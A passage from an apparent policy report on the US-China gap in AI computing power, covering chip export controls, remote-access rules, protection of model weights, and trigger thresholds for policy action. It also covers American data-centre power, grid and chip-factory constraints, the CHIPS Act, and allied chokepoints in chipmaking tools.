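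Congress could give the limits on remote access a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips directly instead of through chip shipments, so it could cover Chinese-run data centres in the United States. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress.

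None of this protects the models themselves. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which a thief could copy in under half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding the model to one megabyte per second, copying it would take 23 days, giving security staff time to notice. The limit need not slow the service much, because a server producing 10,000 tokens per second sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text each second. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. These limits do not stop an employee with physical access to the disks, so companies also need to vet staff, divide access between them and keep few copies of the model.

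Distillation is harder to block because the copier uses the service as a customer would. Ten million answers spread over 20,000 accounts is 500 answers per account, no more than a busy programmer might request in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would miss the copying. Companies have to look for groups of accounts that share payment details, network addresses or suspiciously similar questions, and sharing their findings with each other would help. Stricter identity checks and hiding the model's reasoning also make copying harder, but they cause some inconvenience to honest customers.

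### Selling access on terms

The H200 policy is an example of the terms a government can attach to chip sales. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips do not. The seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and that the buyer screens anyone using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. The chips pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

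The rule also caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers. The cap has little to do with the compute gap, because it depends on how many H200s Americans have bought. It doesn't account for China's other chips or for how quickly Americans are replacing their H200s with better ones.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. Measured in H100-equivalents, that would be more than a third of Huawei's quarterly output, as estimated by Epoch AI. In November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these products and had no plans to resume.

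Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Supporters of selling chips to China argue that dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage, because software written for Nvidia's chips is expensive to move to other chips. They also argue that each sale pays for Nvidia's research and takes a customer from Huawei, whose software improves as more developers use it.

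Critics reply that China is pursuing self-reliance whatever the United States sells. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) supports the sales, but reports that China attached conditions to H200 imports to keep its own chip industry growing. Under these conditions, Chinese companies can use American chips until domestic ones are good enough.

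Tencent's and Alibaba's reactions to the November rule support both sides. The two companies depend on American computing, which gives Washington leverage, but they are also turning to Chinese chips, and that leverage weakens each time Washington uses it.

Renting computing power to China gives the United States more leverage than selling chips. Chips already sold keep working for years, so a threat to stop sales affects only the growth of China's computing power. An American cloud company can end a rental the same day and can watch for misuse until then. A policy of trading access would therefore work better if it offered rentals through American companies before chips. But Beijing can see this too, and would be reluctant to let important work depend on those rentals.

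The quality of the chip matters at least as much as the terms. Nvidia had hoped to sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. The Institute for Progress estimated that these sales would cut the American advantage in new computing power for 2026 from 31-fold to less than fourfold. In the most aggressive export scenario, in which other American companies also sold comparable chips, China would gain slightly more computing power than the United States.

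### Narrowing the controls to military uses

The argument for narrowing the controls is that broad ones reduce American companies' revenue, irritate allies and give China a reason to retaliate. If AI turns out to be a useful general technology like earlier computers, with no decisive advantage for whoever develops it first, a six-month lead in commercial models may not justify these drawbacks. Washington could keep only the controls on weapons laboratories, military suppliers and their front companies, and assign its few investigators to enforcing them. This would also match the official aim of the controls in 2022.

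Brookings makes part of this argument, though it favours looser licensing rather than purely military controls. In February 2026 it argued that AI progress had reached a plateau, so the prospect of superintelligence no longer justified strict controls. That premise now looks wrong, because the length of tasks that models can complete has kept doubling about every four months. The rest of its argument does not depend on a plateau. Controls do give Huawei part of the Chinese market, and they have not kept Chinese models far behind.

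Narrower controls would be hard to enforce because the same chips serve civilian and military users. American officials cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without Beijing's permission, and a civilian owner can lend computing time to a military laboratory without moving any chips. China's armed forces also need so few chips that narrower controls would be even less likely than today's to cut off their supply. They can make it slower and riskier for particular military institutes to get large numbers of chips. That is useful, but it is a much smaller aim than holding back a whole industry.

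### Beijing's likely responses

China's Commerce Ministry objected to the November rule within a day or two, saying it interfered with normal trade and disrupted supply chains. Tao's article, in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese analysts who expect companies to respond to tighter controls by switching to domestic chips, particularly for inference. The analysts also acknowledge China's limits, which a state newspaper has little reason to exaggerate. Xiang Ligang, who follows the telecoms industry, thinks the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time" and names advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

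If Washington tightens the controls, Beijing will probably speed up domestic production, concentrate its best chips in a few laboratories and threaten to retaliate, perhaps by withholding rare earths again. If Washington sells access, Beijing is likely to buy what it lacks and limit imports wherever a Chinese chip will do, as it did with the H200. If Washington narrows the controls, Chinese companies will probably buy heavily while they can. Beijing would still have little reason to relax its drive for self-reliance, since a later US president could reverse the policy.

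### What Rhodium's scenarios imply

In December 2026, Rhodium Group modelled two scenarios, comparing the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, it enforces the limits on remote access, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Both scenarios require Washington to stop smuggling and unregulated rental, because nobody will pay for licensed access while a cheaper illegal route is open.

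| Path | Compute gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12, up from 6 | 17 | 5 |

If China's effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, strict enforcement adds about three months of delay in 2027. In 2030 it adds about seven months if Chinese output grows slowly with or without strict enforcement, and about three if output grows quickly either way.

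Huang and others argue that tight controls would cause Chinese output to grow quickly. Their argument is strongest if strict controls produce rapid growth and selling access prevents it. Even then, Rhodium's figures give a gap of 5 in 2030 under either policy, so strict controls never leave the United States with a smaller lead. They could still be the worse policy if Chinese growth exceeded Rhodium's optimistic case, or if the harm from retaliation and lost sales outweighed the benefit of a few more months of lead.

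Rhodium expects Washington to commit to neither path, because it fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of technology executives in the White House keeps changing. That could combine the drawbacks of both, because on-and-off sales supply China with chips while giving it a reason not to rely on them.

### Which future the policy assumes

In January 2026, Jake Sullivan, who in 2022 had announced the aim of keeping the largest possible lead, and Tal Feldman, who had built AI systems in government, proposed a way to choose among these options. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, republished by Kritik Bakis as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will stay limited and uneven for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each question has two possible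 answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

| AI progress | Copying | China | What Sullivan and Feldman advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect model weights, compute and key staff |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build resilience; use chip controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
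| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences or to block others |
| Limited | Hard | Racing | Keep controls, without hindering sales to the rest of the world |
| Limited | Hard | Not racing | Give partners access, but keep critical parts at home |
| Limited | Easy | Racing | Expect little from controls; spread American systems abroad |
| Limited | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment and price |

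One recommendation is for officials to choose the scenario they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how much harm the policy would do in the other scenarios. Officials should also have a plan ready for each scenario and update their estimates of how likely each one is as evidence arrives.

The framework is most useful for showing what each camp assumes. Brookings' case for looser controls, for example, depends on superintelligence being far off. As an invented example, suppose tight controls do one unit of harm through lost sales and friction, but bring 20 units of benefit if superintelligence arrives while the lead lasts. The controls are then worth keeping if the chance of this happening is above 5 per cent, so someone who thinks superintelligence is improbable could still favour them.

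Whether copying is easy is the hardest question to answer yes or no. Chinese developers match American models within months, which suggests that it is, but they have far fewer chips to run the copied models on. Sullivan and Feldman partly deal with this by asking why copying is easy. If the reason is distillation or theft, chip controls still limit how widely China can use what it copies, but if the reason is that China makes good chips, the controls are "essentially useless". The outcomes in Rhodium's strict scenario also depend on Chinese chip output, which makes it the most important number for officials to watch.

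They also recommend asking which policies a government can reverse. A government that withholds a chip now can still sell it next year, but it can't recall a chip it has sold. Lost customers are also hard to win back, though Huawei's shortage of good memory limits how many it can take in the next year or so. For 2027, this favours repairing the controls and offering at most some supervised rentals. The case for doing so gets weaker if Chinese production grows quickly.

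### A table of triggers

A trigger is an observable event or measurement that officials agree in advance will set off a planned action. Tao reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett offered an informal one in late November, when he said Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Hassett did not say how many chips would count, who would confirm that they had arrived or how soon anyone would act.

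The illustrative table below fills in those details. The thresholds are starting points for argument, and the actions include loosening as well as tightening.

| Indicator | Threshold | Action | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted chips a buyer cannot account for | More than 5 per cent, 30 days after a request | Stop shipments to the buyer at once; decide on an Entity List entry within 60 days | Bureau of Industry and Security |
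| Unlicensed rental to Chinese companies | More than 12,000,000 TPP at one operator after 17 February 2027 | Refuse the operator new chips until it complies | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Licensed chip sales to China | Above a quarter of China's own output for two quarters running, in H100-equivalents | Suspend new licences | Commerce Department |
| China's own AI chip output | Above 15 per cent of Nvidia's for a year, in H100-equivalents | Decide within 90 days whether to trade or narrow the chip controls | National Security Council |
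| Capability lag on private tests | Under three months in two successive assessments | Limit access to the newest models; speed up repairs to critical software | CAISI measures; National Security Council directs |
| Theft of a frontier model's weights | One confirmed case | Assume that the rival can use the model; warn operators of critical systems within 72 hours | FBI and Department of Homeland Security |

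Past events allow a rough test of some of these thresholds. Nvidia counted about 37 per cent fewer chips at Megaspeed's sites than Megaspeed was known to have imported. Under these thresholds, shipments would have stopped a month after the first request, even if nobody had proved where the chips went. By the rough estimate above, the H200 sales equalled 36 per cent of Huawei's output in one quarter, so new licences would probably have been suspended after a second quarter like it.

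China's output is far below the threshold, since Huawei's is only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's. If Chinese output reached 15 per cent of Nvidia's, and American companies bought about 70 per cent of Nvidia's chips, China would be adding compute from domestic chips alone at about a fifth of the American rate. That would be consistent with the fivefold gap that Rhodium projects if Chinese production grows quickly under strict controls.

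### How triggers fail

Disputes over data can stop governments from acting on a trigger. Suppose the table had set one at 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 would have met that threshold, but its range starts at 290,000, and anyone who opposed action could have cited the lower figure. The table therefore bases its trigger on chips that a buyer cannot account for. The buyer has the records and loses its supply if it does not produce them, so smugglers no longer benefit from uncertainty. American officials cannot audit Chinese factories, so for those the table sets a deadline for a decision but does not specify what to decide.

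Sellers can also delay an action even when its conditions have clearly been met. The reported pause in the Megaspeed investigation shows that this may take little pressure. A company threatened with losing a large customer will lobby harder than anyone who gains from enforcement. Sellers can also redesign products to fall just below a limit, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20, and data centres could stay below one by renting out 750 chips at a time. Officials need the power to change a threshold quickly when many companies are operating just below it.

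Some triggers fail because nobody obeys them. The AI Diffusion Rule had numerical caps, dates and a responsible agency, but the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that it never enforced the rule. The November rule has a similar weakness. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which announced the rule, credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it, but the bureau has to carry it out. If the February deadline passes and the data centres that ignored it face no consequences, their operators will reasonably take the next deadline less seriously.

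Congress could reduce this risk by requiring shipments to a buyer with missing chips to stop automatically on the thirty-first day unless the president signed a waiver and sent Congress the reasons. A president could still give way to a seller or to Beijing, and sometimes should, because the data may be wrong or a negotiation may matter more.

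## Expanding computing power at home

Export controls widen the compute gap by slowing the rival. A country can also widen it by building computing power faster at home, which works even if smuggling goes undetected. The more chips get past the controls, the more the country's lead has to come from building. In the CSIS paper on the compute gap, Harithas treats the controls as half of a strategy, with industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad as the other half.

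### The arithmetic of a ratio

Suppose a country starts with k₀ times as much compute as its rival. If its compute grows g-fold a year and the rival's grows r-fold, the gap after t years is

k₀ × (g/r)ᵗ

The American and Chinese shares of AI compute since 2022, 72 and about 10 per cent in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, give a starting gap of about 7. Worldwide, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimates. If American compute keeps growing at that rate while China's grows 3.5-fold, the gap after three years is

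7 × (2.5/3.5)³ ≈ 2.6

The United States would lose most of its advantage even while building far more computing power than China. In the first year it would add 10.5 units of compute for every 2.5 that China added, but its total would fall from seven times China's to five times. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, the time China needed to reach the current American level would fall from about ten months to five.

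| Growth at home | Rival's growth | Gap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.6 |
| 3-fold | 3.5-fold | 4.4 |
| 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 7 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 32 |

If a rival's computing power grows 3.5-fold a year, keeping the gap at sevenfold requires the same growth at home. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that China could grow about that fast. They show Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory shrinking from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these changes mean that the computing output Huawei's memory supply allows would rise from about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's to about a hundredth. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's could then grow roughly 3.5-fold a year.

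But Huawei would be growing from almost nothing, and most of China's compute is now foreign. China's total compute could grow 3.5-fold a year only with a lot of smuggling or licensed sales, or with unexpectedly good Chinese factories. A 3.5-fold rate is therefore a pessimistic assumption for the next three years, though it becomes more plausible once Chinese chips make up most of China's supply.

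### What more compute buys

The most obvious use of more computing power is larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. If both sites achieved 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about five weeks at Horinger and two and a half days at Colossus 2. In four months, Colossus 2 could complete a run nearly 50 times that size.

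Laboratories also need compute for experiments. A laboratory that tests 100 ideas, each with a hundredth of the compute of its final training run, uses as much compute on the tests as on the run. With twice the compute, it can test twice as many ideas or test them at a larger scale, where results better predict what will work.

The rest goes to deployment, including the government's own use of AI. Newer chips help with deployment more than their raw speed suggests, because they also have better memory and faster links. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

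A leading laboratory's computing power can grow faster than its country's for a while. The top laboratories still use a minority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so they can take a larger share. Once they have most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that making the total grow faster would take dramatic economic changes.

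### Electricity and grid connections

AI chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Compute that grows 2.5-fold a year therefore needs about 1.8 times as much power each year (2.5/1.4). AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. If the United States' share of that power matches its share of the compute, it had about 21 gigawatts and would need about 120 by the end of 2028. If compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead, the country would need about 330 gigawatts, more than 40 per cent of the record peak demand on the American grid.

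Nobody is planning for enough electricity to keep AI computing power growing at its current pace. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, and use by all data centres to rise from 485 terawatt-hours to 950 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Tripling in five years means growing about 1.25-fold a year. Even if chips keep improving as they have, computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year, well short of the current pace. The IEA thinks that bottlenecks make a faster rise before 2030 less likely, but that demand could turn out higher after that.

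Besides building power plants, countries have to connect them and the data centres to the grid, which can take years. Before a new plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator simulates the network at peak demand, works out which lines and transformers would overload, and sends the developer an estimate of the cost of upgrading them. If the developer drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue. Developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of their requests since 2000, many of them speculative or duplicates. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). In October 2025, there were requests to connect 143.5 gigawatts of data centres to the main Texas grid, whose record demand is 85.9 gigawatts.

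CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the binding constraint on American computing and reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. Epoch AI has argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, which makes sense for a rich developer. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, should cost well over $40 billion for 1.2 gigawatts, or more than $33 billion per gigawatt. A gas plant costs perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion per gigawatt, so a developer would rather pay for its own plant than leave chips idle. xAI, for example, installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines in Memphis, where it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid at first.

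Individual projects such as xAI's can get around the shortage of power, but it still limits how much a country can build in total. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre uses, and that such plants may supply only 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the IEA's work, a new gas turbine takes five years to arrive and a transformer two to three. Manufacturers are reluctant to build many new factories for what might be a short boom.

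### Packaging, memory and factories

More electricity helps only if there are chips to use it. In late 2024 the tightest limit on chip production was advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory dies on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded, and by 2025 memory had become the bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). High-bandwidth memory now makes up about two-thirds of those four companies' component spending. Its three big makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI and the IEA both expect the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

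Until then, a government that helps its data centres buy more chips will mostly take them from other customers, many of them in allied countries. This increases computing power in the United States but not the combined total for the United States and its allies. Processors are likely to be the next component in short supply, because AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025 and will need a larger share as they move to newer manufacturing processes.

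Building new factories is too slow to help before the end of the decade. Micron has delayed the opening of its first memory factory in New York from 2028 to late 2030, and Intel has delayed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). County officials blamed Micron's delay on shortages of labour and supplies, while Intel cited weak demand. But TSMC, which has plenty of AI customers, reportedly brought forward mass production at its second Arizona factory from 2028 to 2027.

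### Neighbours and electricity bills

Residents can delay a project that has money, chips and power. Micron's plan to fill more than 200 acres of wetland led to a long federal review and then to lawsuits. The packaging company Amkor moved its planned plant to another site in Peoria, Arizona. According to one local report, it moved partly because residents feared that industrial chemicals would reach their water, though the city cited market demand and a larger project. Production there will start in 2028 instead of 2027. The IEA finds that communities are also opposing data centres because of concerns about electricity prices and the environment.

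The complaint that data centres raise electricity bills has some basis. In 2025, suppliers on PJM, the largest American grid, paid $14.7 billion at auction to secure enough generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. But Works in Progress calculates that the cost would have been 63 per cent lower if PJM had connected 30 per cent of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more. According to the IEA, a large, steady customer can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity. Regulators can limit the effect on bills by charging data centres for the grid upgrades they require, and by offering faster connections to those that agree to use less power at peak times.

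### Permits, land and a faster queue

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed exempting more data-centre projects from detailed environmental review and building some on federal land. President Trump signed an order the same day on permits for projects that need more than 100 megawatts. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

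These measures cost the Treasury very little, but they address only a small part of the delay. Federal environmental review applies when a federal agency has to approve or fund a project, and the biggest American data centres, including Colossus 2 and Abilene, are on private land. Congress had already exempted many subsidised chip factories from review in 2024, but Micron's still needed a review because of wetlands on its site. Data centres built on federal land would also still need a grid connection.

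Changing the queue would probably do more. Texas lets power plants connect before grid upgrades are finished if they agree to shut down when lines are overloaded. This is a large part of why projects there move faster than anywhere else in the country. Works in Progress also proposes auctioning places in a fast lane, so that developers with real customers can get ahead of speculators. Neither change needs much public money. However, the demand the queue has to handle keeps growing. Fortune (2026) cites a forecast from the grid watchdog NERC that summer peak demand in North America will rise by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, a rise 69 per cent larger than NERC had forecast a year earlier.

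### The CHIPS Act after four years

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise American chip factories and $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department agrees milestones with each company, such as finishing a building or reaching a level of production, and pays as the company meets them. Companies can also claim a tax credit, now 35 per cent, on factories and equipment, but only for projects that start construction before 31 December 2026.

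By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. Intel received $7.9 billion of that. Eleven other companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their contractual deadlines, and another 125 were in progress.

In August 2025 the government took a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel, then worth $8.9 billion, in return for subsidies it had already awarded. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents showing that the Commerce Department told Intel the deal was not a negotiation. A judge will hear the case on 10 December. The stake gives taxpayers a share of any profit, and the government can buy another 5 per cent cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business. But the department also deleted Intel's remaining milestones and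 declared all six of its projects complete, including the unfinished Ohio factory. The government thereby gave up its main way of making Intel build. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* objects that Intel could spend the money on lawsuits.

The research half has delivered much less. The department cancelled $7.8 billion in awards, including $7.4 billion for a national research centre. It said the previous administration had set up the centre's operator illegally. GAO found that at least two years of planning were lost because of the change. The department also cancelled or paused awards for advanced packaging. It has since given $150 million to xLight, which is developing a new light source for EUV lithography, and up to $389 million to four companies working mainly on power semiconductors (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*,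 2026). *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a broader shift from subsidising foundries to supporting the whole supply chain for AI computing.

It is unclear how many of these factories companies would have built without subsidies. TSMC's and Micron's awards now cover less than 4 per cent of their planned investment, too little to decide whether a factory gets built, while Samsung's covers 12.8 per cent. If only one subsidised factory in five depended on the money, the government would pay five subsidies for each extra factory, or about a fifth of a factory's price at TSMC's rate and nearly two-thirds at Samsung's. There is some evidence that subsidies mattered. A National Bureau of Economic Research paper cited by the Congressional Research Service found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of the money in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier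 bill. Officials now consider whether a project needs the subsidy to be viable in the United States when they make awards to makers of materials and equipment, but they did not list that test for the big chip factories.

### Loans, purchases and the risk of a bust

With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't, so the borrower pays less interest. On a $10 billion loan with a 5 per cent chance of default and half the money recoverable, the expected cost to the government is $250 million. If the guarantee cuts the interest rate by two percentage points, the borrower saves $200 million a year. In October 2025 the Energy Department guaranteed $1.6 billion for the utility AEP to rebuild transmission lines, and in November it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor was not due to run before 2027.

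The government could end up bearing the losses from overbuilding. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five biggest spenders were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to be investing more than their operations bring in, and computing infrastructure has doubled its share of American GDP to 1.4 per cent. Epoch AI thinks a lack of finance is unlikely to stop the growth soon, but the IEA warns that the build-up now depends on sentiment in capital markets. If sentiment worsens, a government that has guaranteed data centres will own chips that lose most of their value within a few years. Transmission lines are much safer to guarantee because they last for decades and serve other customers.

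A subsidy makes a factory cheaper to build but doesn't supply customers, and Intel said in 2025 that it might cancel its Ohio project for lack of them. A government can guarantee some demand by promising to buy part of a factory's output at a fixed price, which costs little if the market is strong and a lot if it isn't. The nearest American example in chips is Secure Enclave, a $3.2 billion programme to have Intel make advanced chips for the Defense Department. It secures chips for weapons, but the armed forces buy too few to keep a leading factory busy.

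### Public computing for researchers

The National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since January 2024. It gives university researchers free time on government supercomputers and on clouds that companies contribute, and has supported several hundred projects. The Action Plan backed it. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. A third of that would buy about 29,000 chips at $30,000 each, a fortieth of the number in Colossus 2. That is enough for academics to test models and study their safety, which companies may neglect, but too few to measurably change the gap in computing power between countries.

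### Compute a government can call on

The government doesn't own most of the compute in the American total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and have promised nearly all of it to customers or their own products. A government that suddenly needed to search thousands of critical programs for flaws could have to wait for compute behind commercial users, including advertisers.

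The government has a few ways to get computing power ahead of other customers. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president make companies fill government orders first, although no president has used it to claim a large part of a commercial cloud. The Action Plan proposed that the Defense Department sign agreements in advance for priority access in a national emergency. The government can also own the machines. In October 2025, the Energy Department and Nvidia announced Solstice, a planned system of 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. It would have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s, a fifth of Colossus 2's.

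Advance agreements look like the best value, and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet is a good model for them. Airlines in the programme pledge aircraft to the military for emergencies and get government business in peacetime. The Pentagon last called on them in 2021, for the evacuation from Afghanistan. If the five companies pledged 5 per cent of their compute, the reserve would be about 3.5 per cent of the world's total, or a third of China's compute. A contract would have to settle how many hours' notice the companies get, which customers lose service and who pays them. Hospitals and banks use the same clouds, so the companies would need to know in advance which work they could safely interrupt. They would also need cleared staff and secure networks for classified work, and at least one rehearsal a year.

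A reserve of computing power is of little use if an enemy can destroy it. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The IEA reports that combatants have already targeted data centres in conflict zones. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build bigger sites first. Inference is easier to spread out than training, so a government could require companies to distribute their pledged capacity across several regions and grids.

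### China's power and America's chips

China has the opposite problem. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge that China leads in energy while the G7 and its partners dominate in chips and cloud computing. The IEA expects China's electricity demand to grow 5.5 per cent in 2026, compared with close to 2 per cent in the United States (*Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*). China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so this growth would add about 550 terawatt-hours, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

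At Horinger, cheap power partly makes up for worse chips. The site uses about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1,300 for an actual H100 in a standard server. China can afford the extra electricity, but it still needs enough chips. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 Horinger's power will double and its compute will grow by three-quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Record-setting American sites were already more than twice that size in 2025.

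China also has less private money to spend. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion and China's at $12.4 billion, although these figures leave out state funding. Beijing's advantage is that it can direct the resources it has. Since 2022 it has been building a national network to pool computing power across the country, much like electricity, with 60 per cent of it in designated hubs. If Chinese factories solve their memory problem, China will already have the electricity to run their chips, while American developers may still be waiting for grid connections. Expanding the American grid is therefore more urgent than its effect on next year's gap would suggest.

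### Does building faster make the race more dangerous?

Export controls and domestic construction can produce the same ratio of American to rival computing power, but they affect safety differently. Construction speeds up the leader instead of slowing the rival, so dangerous abilities appear sooner, and a rival that stays six months behind also gets them sooner. A power company, for example, then has less time to repair its software, even though the American lead is as long as before. Anyone who mainly fears the technology should prefer to achieve a given lead through controls.

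The usual argument is that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it for testing and security, while one that is barely ahead will cut corners. This is plausible, but companies competing with each other at home have little reason to use the lead that way. More compute can also directly help defenders find and repair flaws, but only if they get a share of it.

Subsidies have little effect on how fast computing power expands. The $13.1 billion paid under the CHIPS Act by April is less than 2 per cent of what the largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026 alone. Permits and grid connections matter much more, because they limit everything those companies build. The government could also bargain with them by offering the fastest connections to developers that accept outside safety tests, protect their model weights against foreign spies and pledge part of their capacity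 to an emergency reserve.

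## Coordinating with allies

The United States can expand its own computing power, but it can't control on its own how fast China's grows. Rhodium Group projects that under strict American enforcement, the compute gap in 2030 will range from 5 to 17, depending on how fast Chinese chip output grows. That growth depends heavily on machines, spare parts and engineers from the Netherlands and Japan.

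Allied governments want something in return for their cooperation. Most of them have no domestic frontier AI lab and depend on American models, and in June 2026 they learned how quickly the US government could cut off their access.

### The chokepoints that allies hold

China can't buy ASML's EUV machines, but it has imported hundreds of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, the type SMIC used to reach the 7-nanometre class. These machines need constant servicing by ASML, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for tighter controls. American law bars the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still service equipment there, including tools they could no longer sell there, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*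 explains.

A ban on sales only slows the growth of China's chip industry, while a ban on servicing would also affect the machines it already owns. A lithography machine has to line up each exposure to within a few nanometres, and its lasers and optics wear out. Without the maker's parts and engineers, a factory would gradually produce fewer working chips. The speed of this decline is hard to predict because Chinese factories can stockpile parts and train their own technicians.

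Japan also supplies materials, and two of its companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the silicon wafers used for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. South Korea matters most for memory. Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory is nearly gone, so stopping smuggled Korean memory would hurt it more now than a year ago. Taiwan's main task is to check who is ordering chips from TSMC, so that front companies can't obtain processor dies for Huawei again.

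### What the MATCH Act would require

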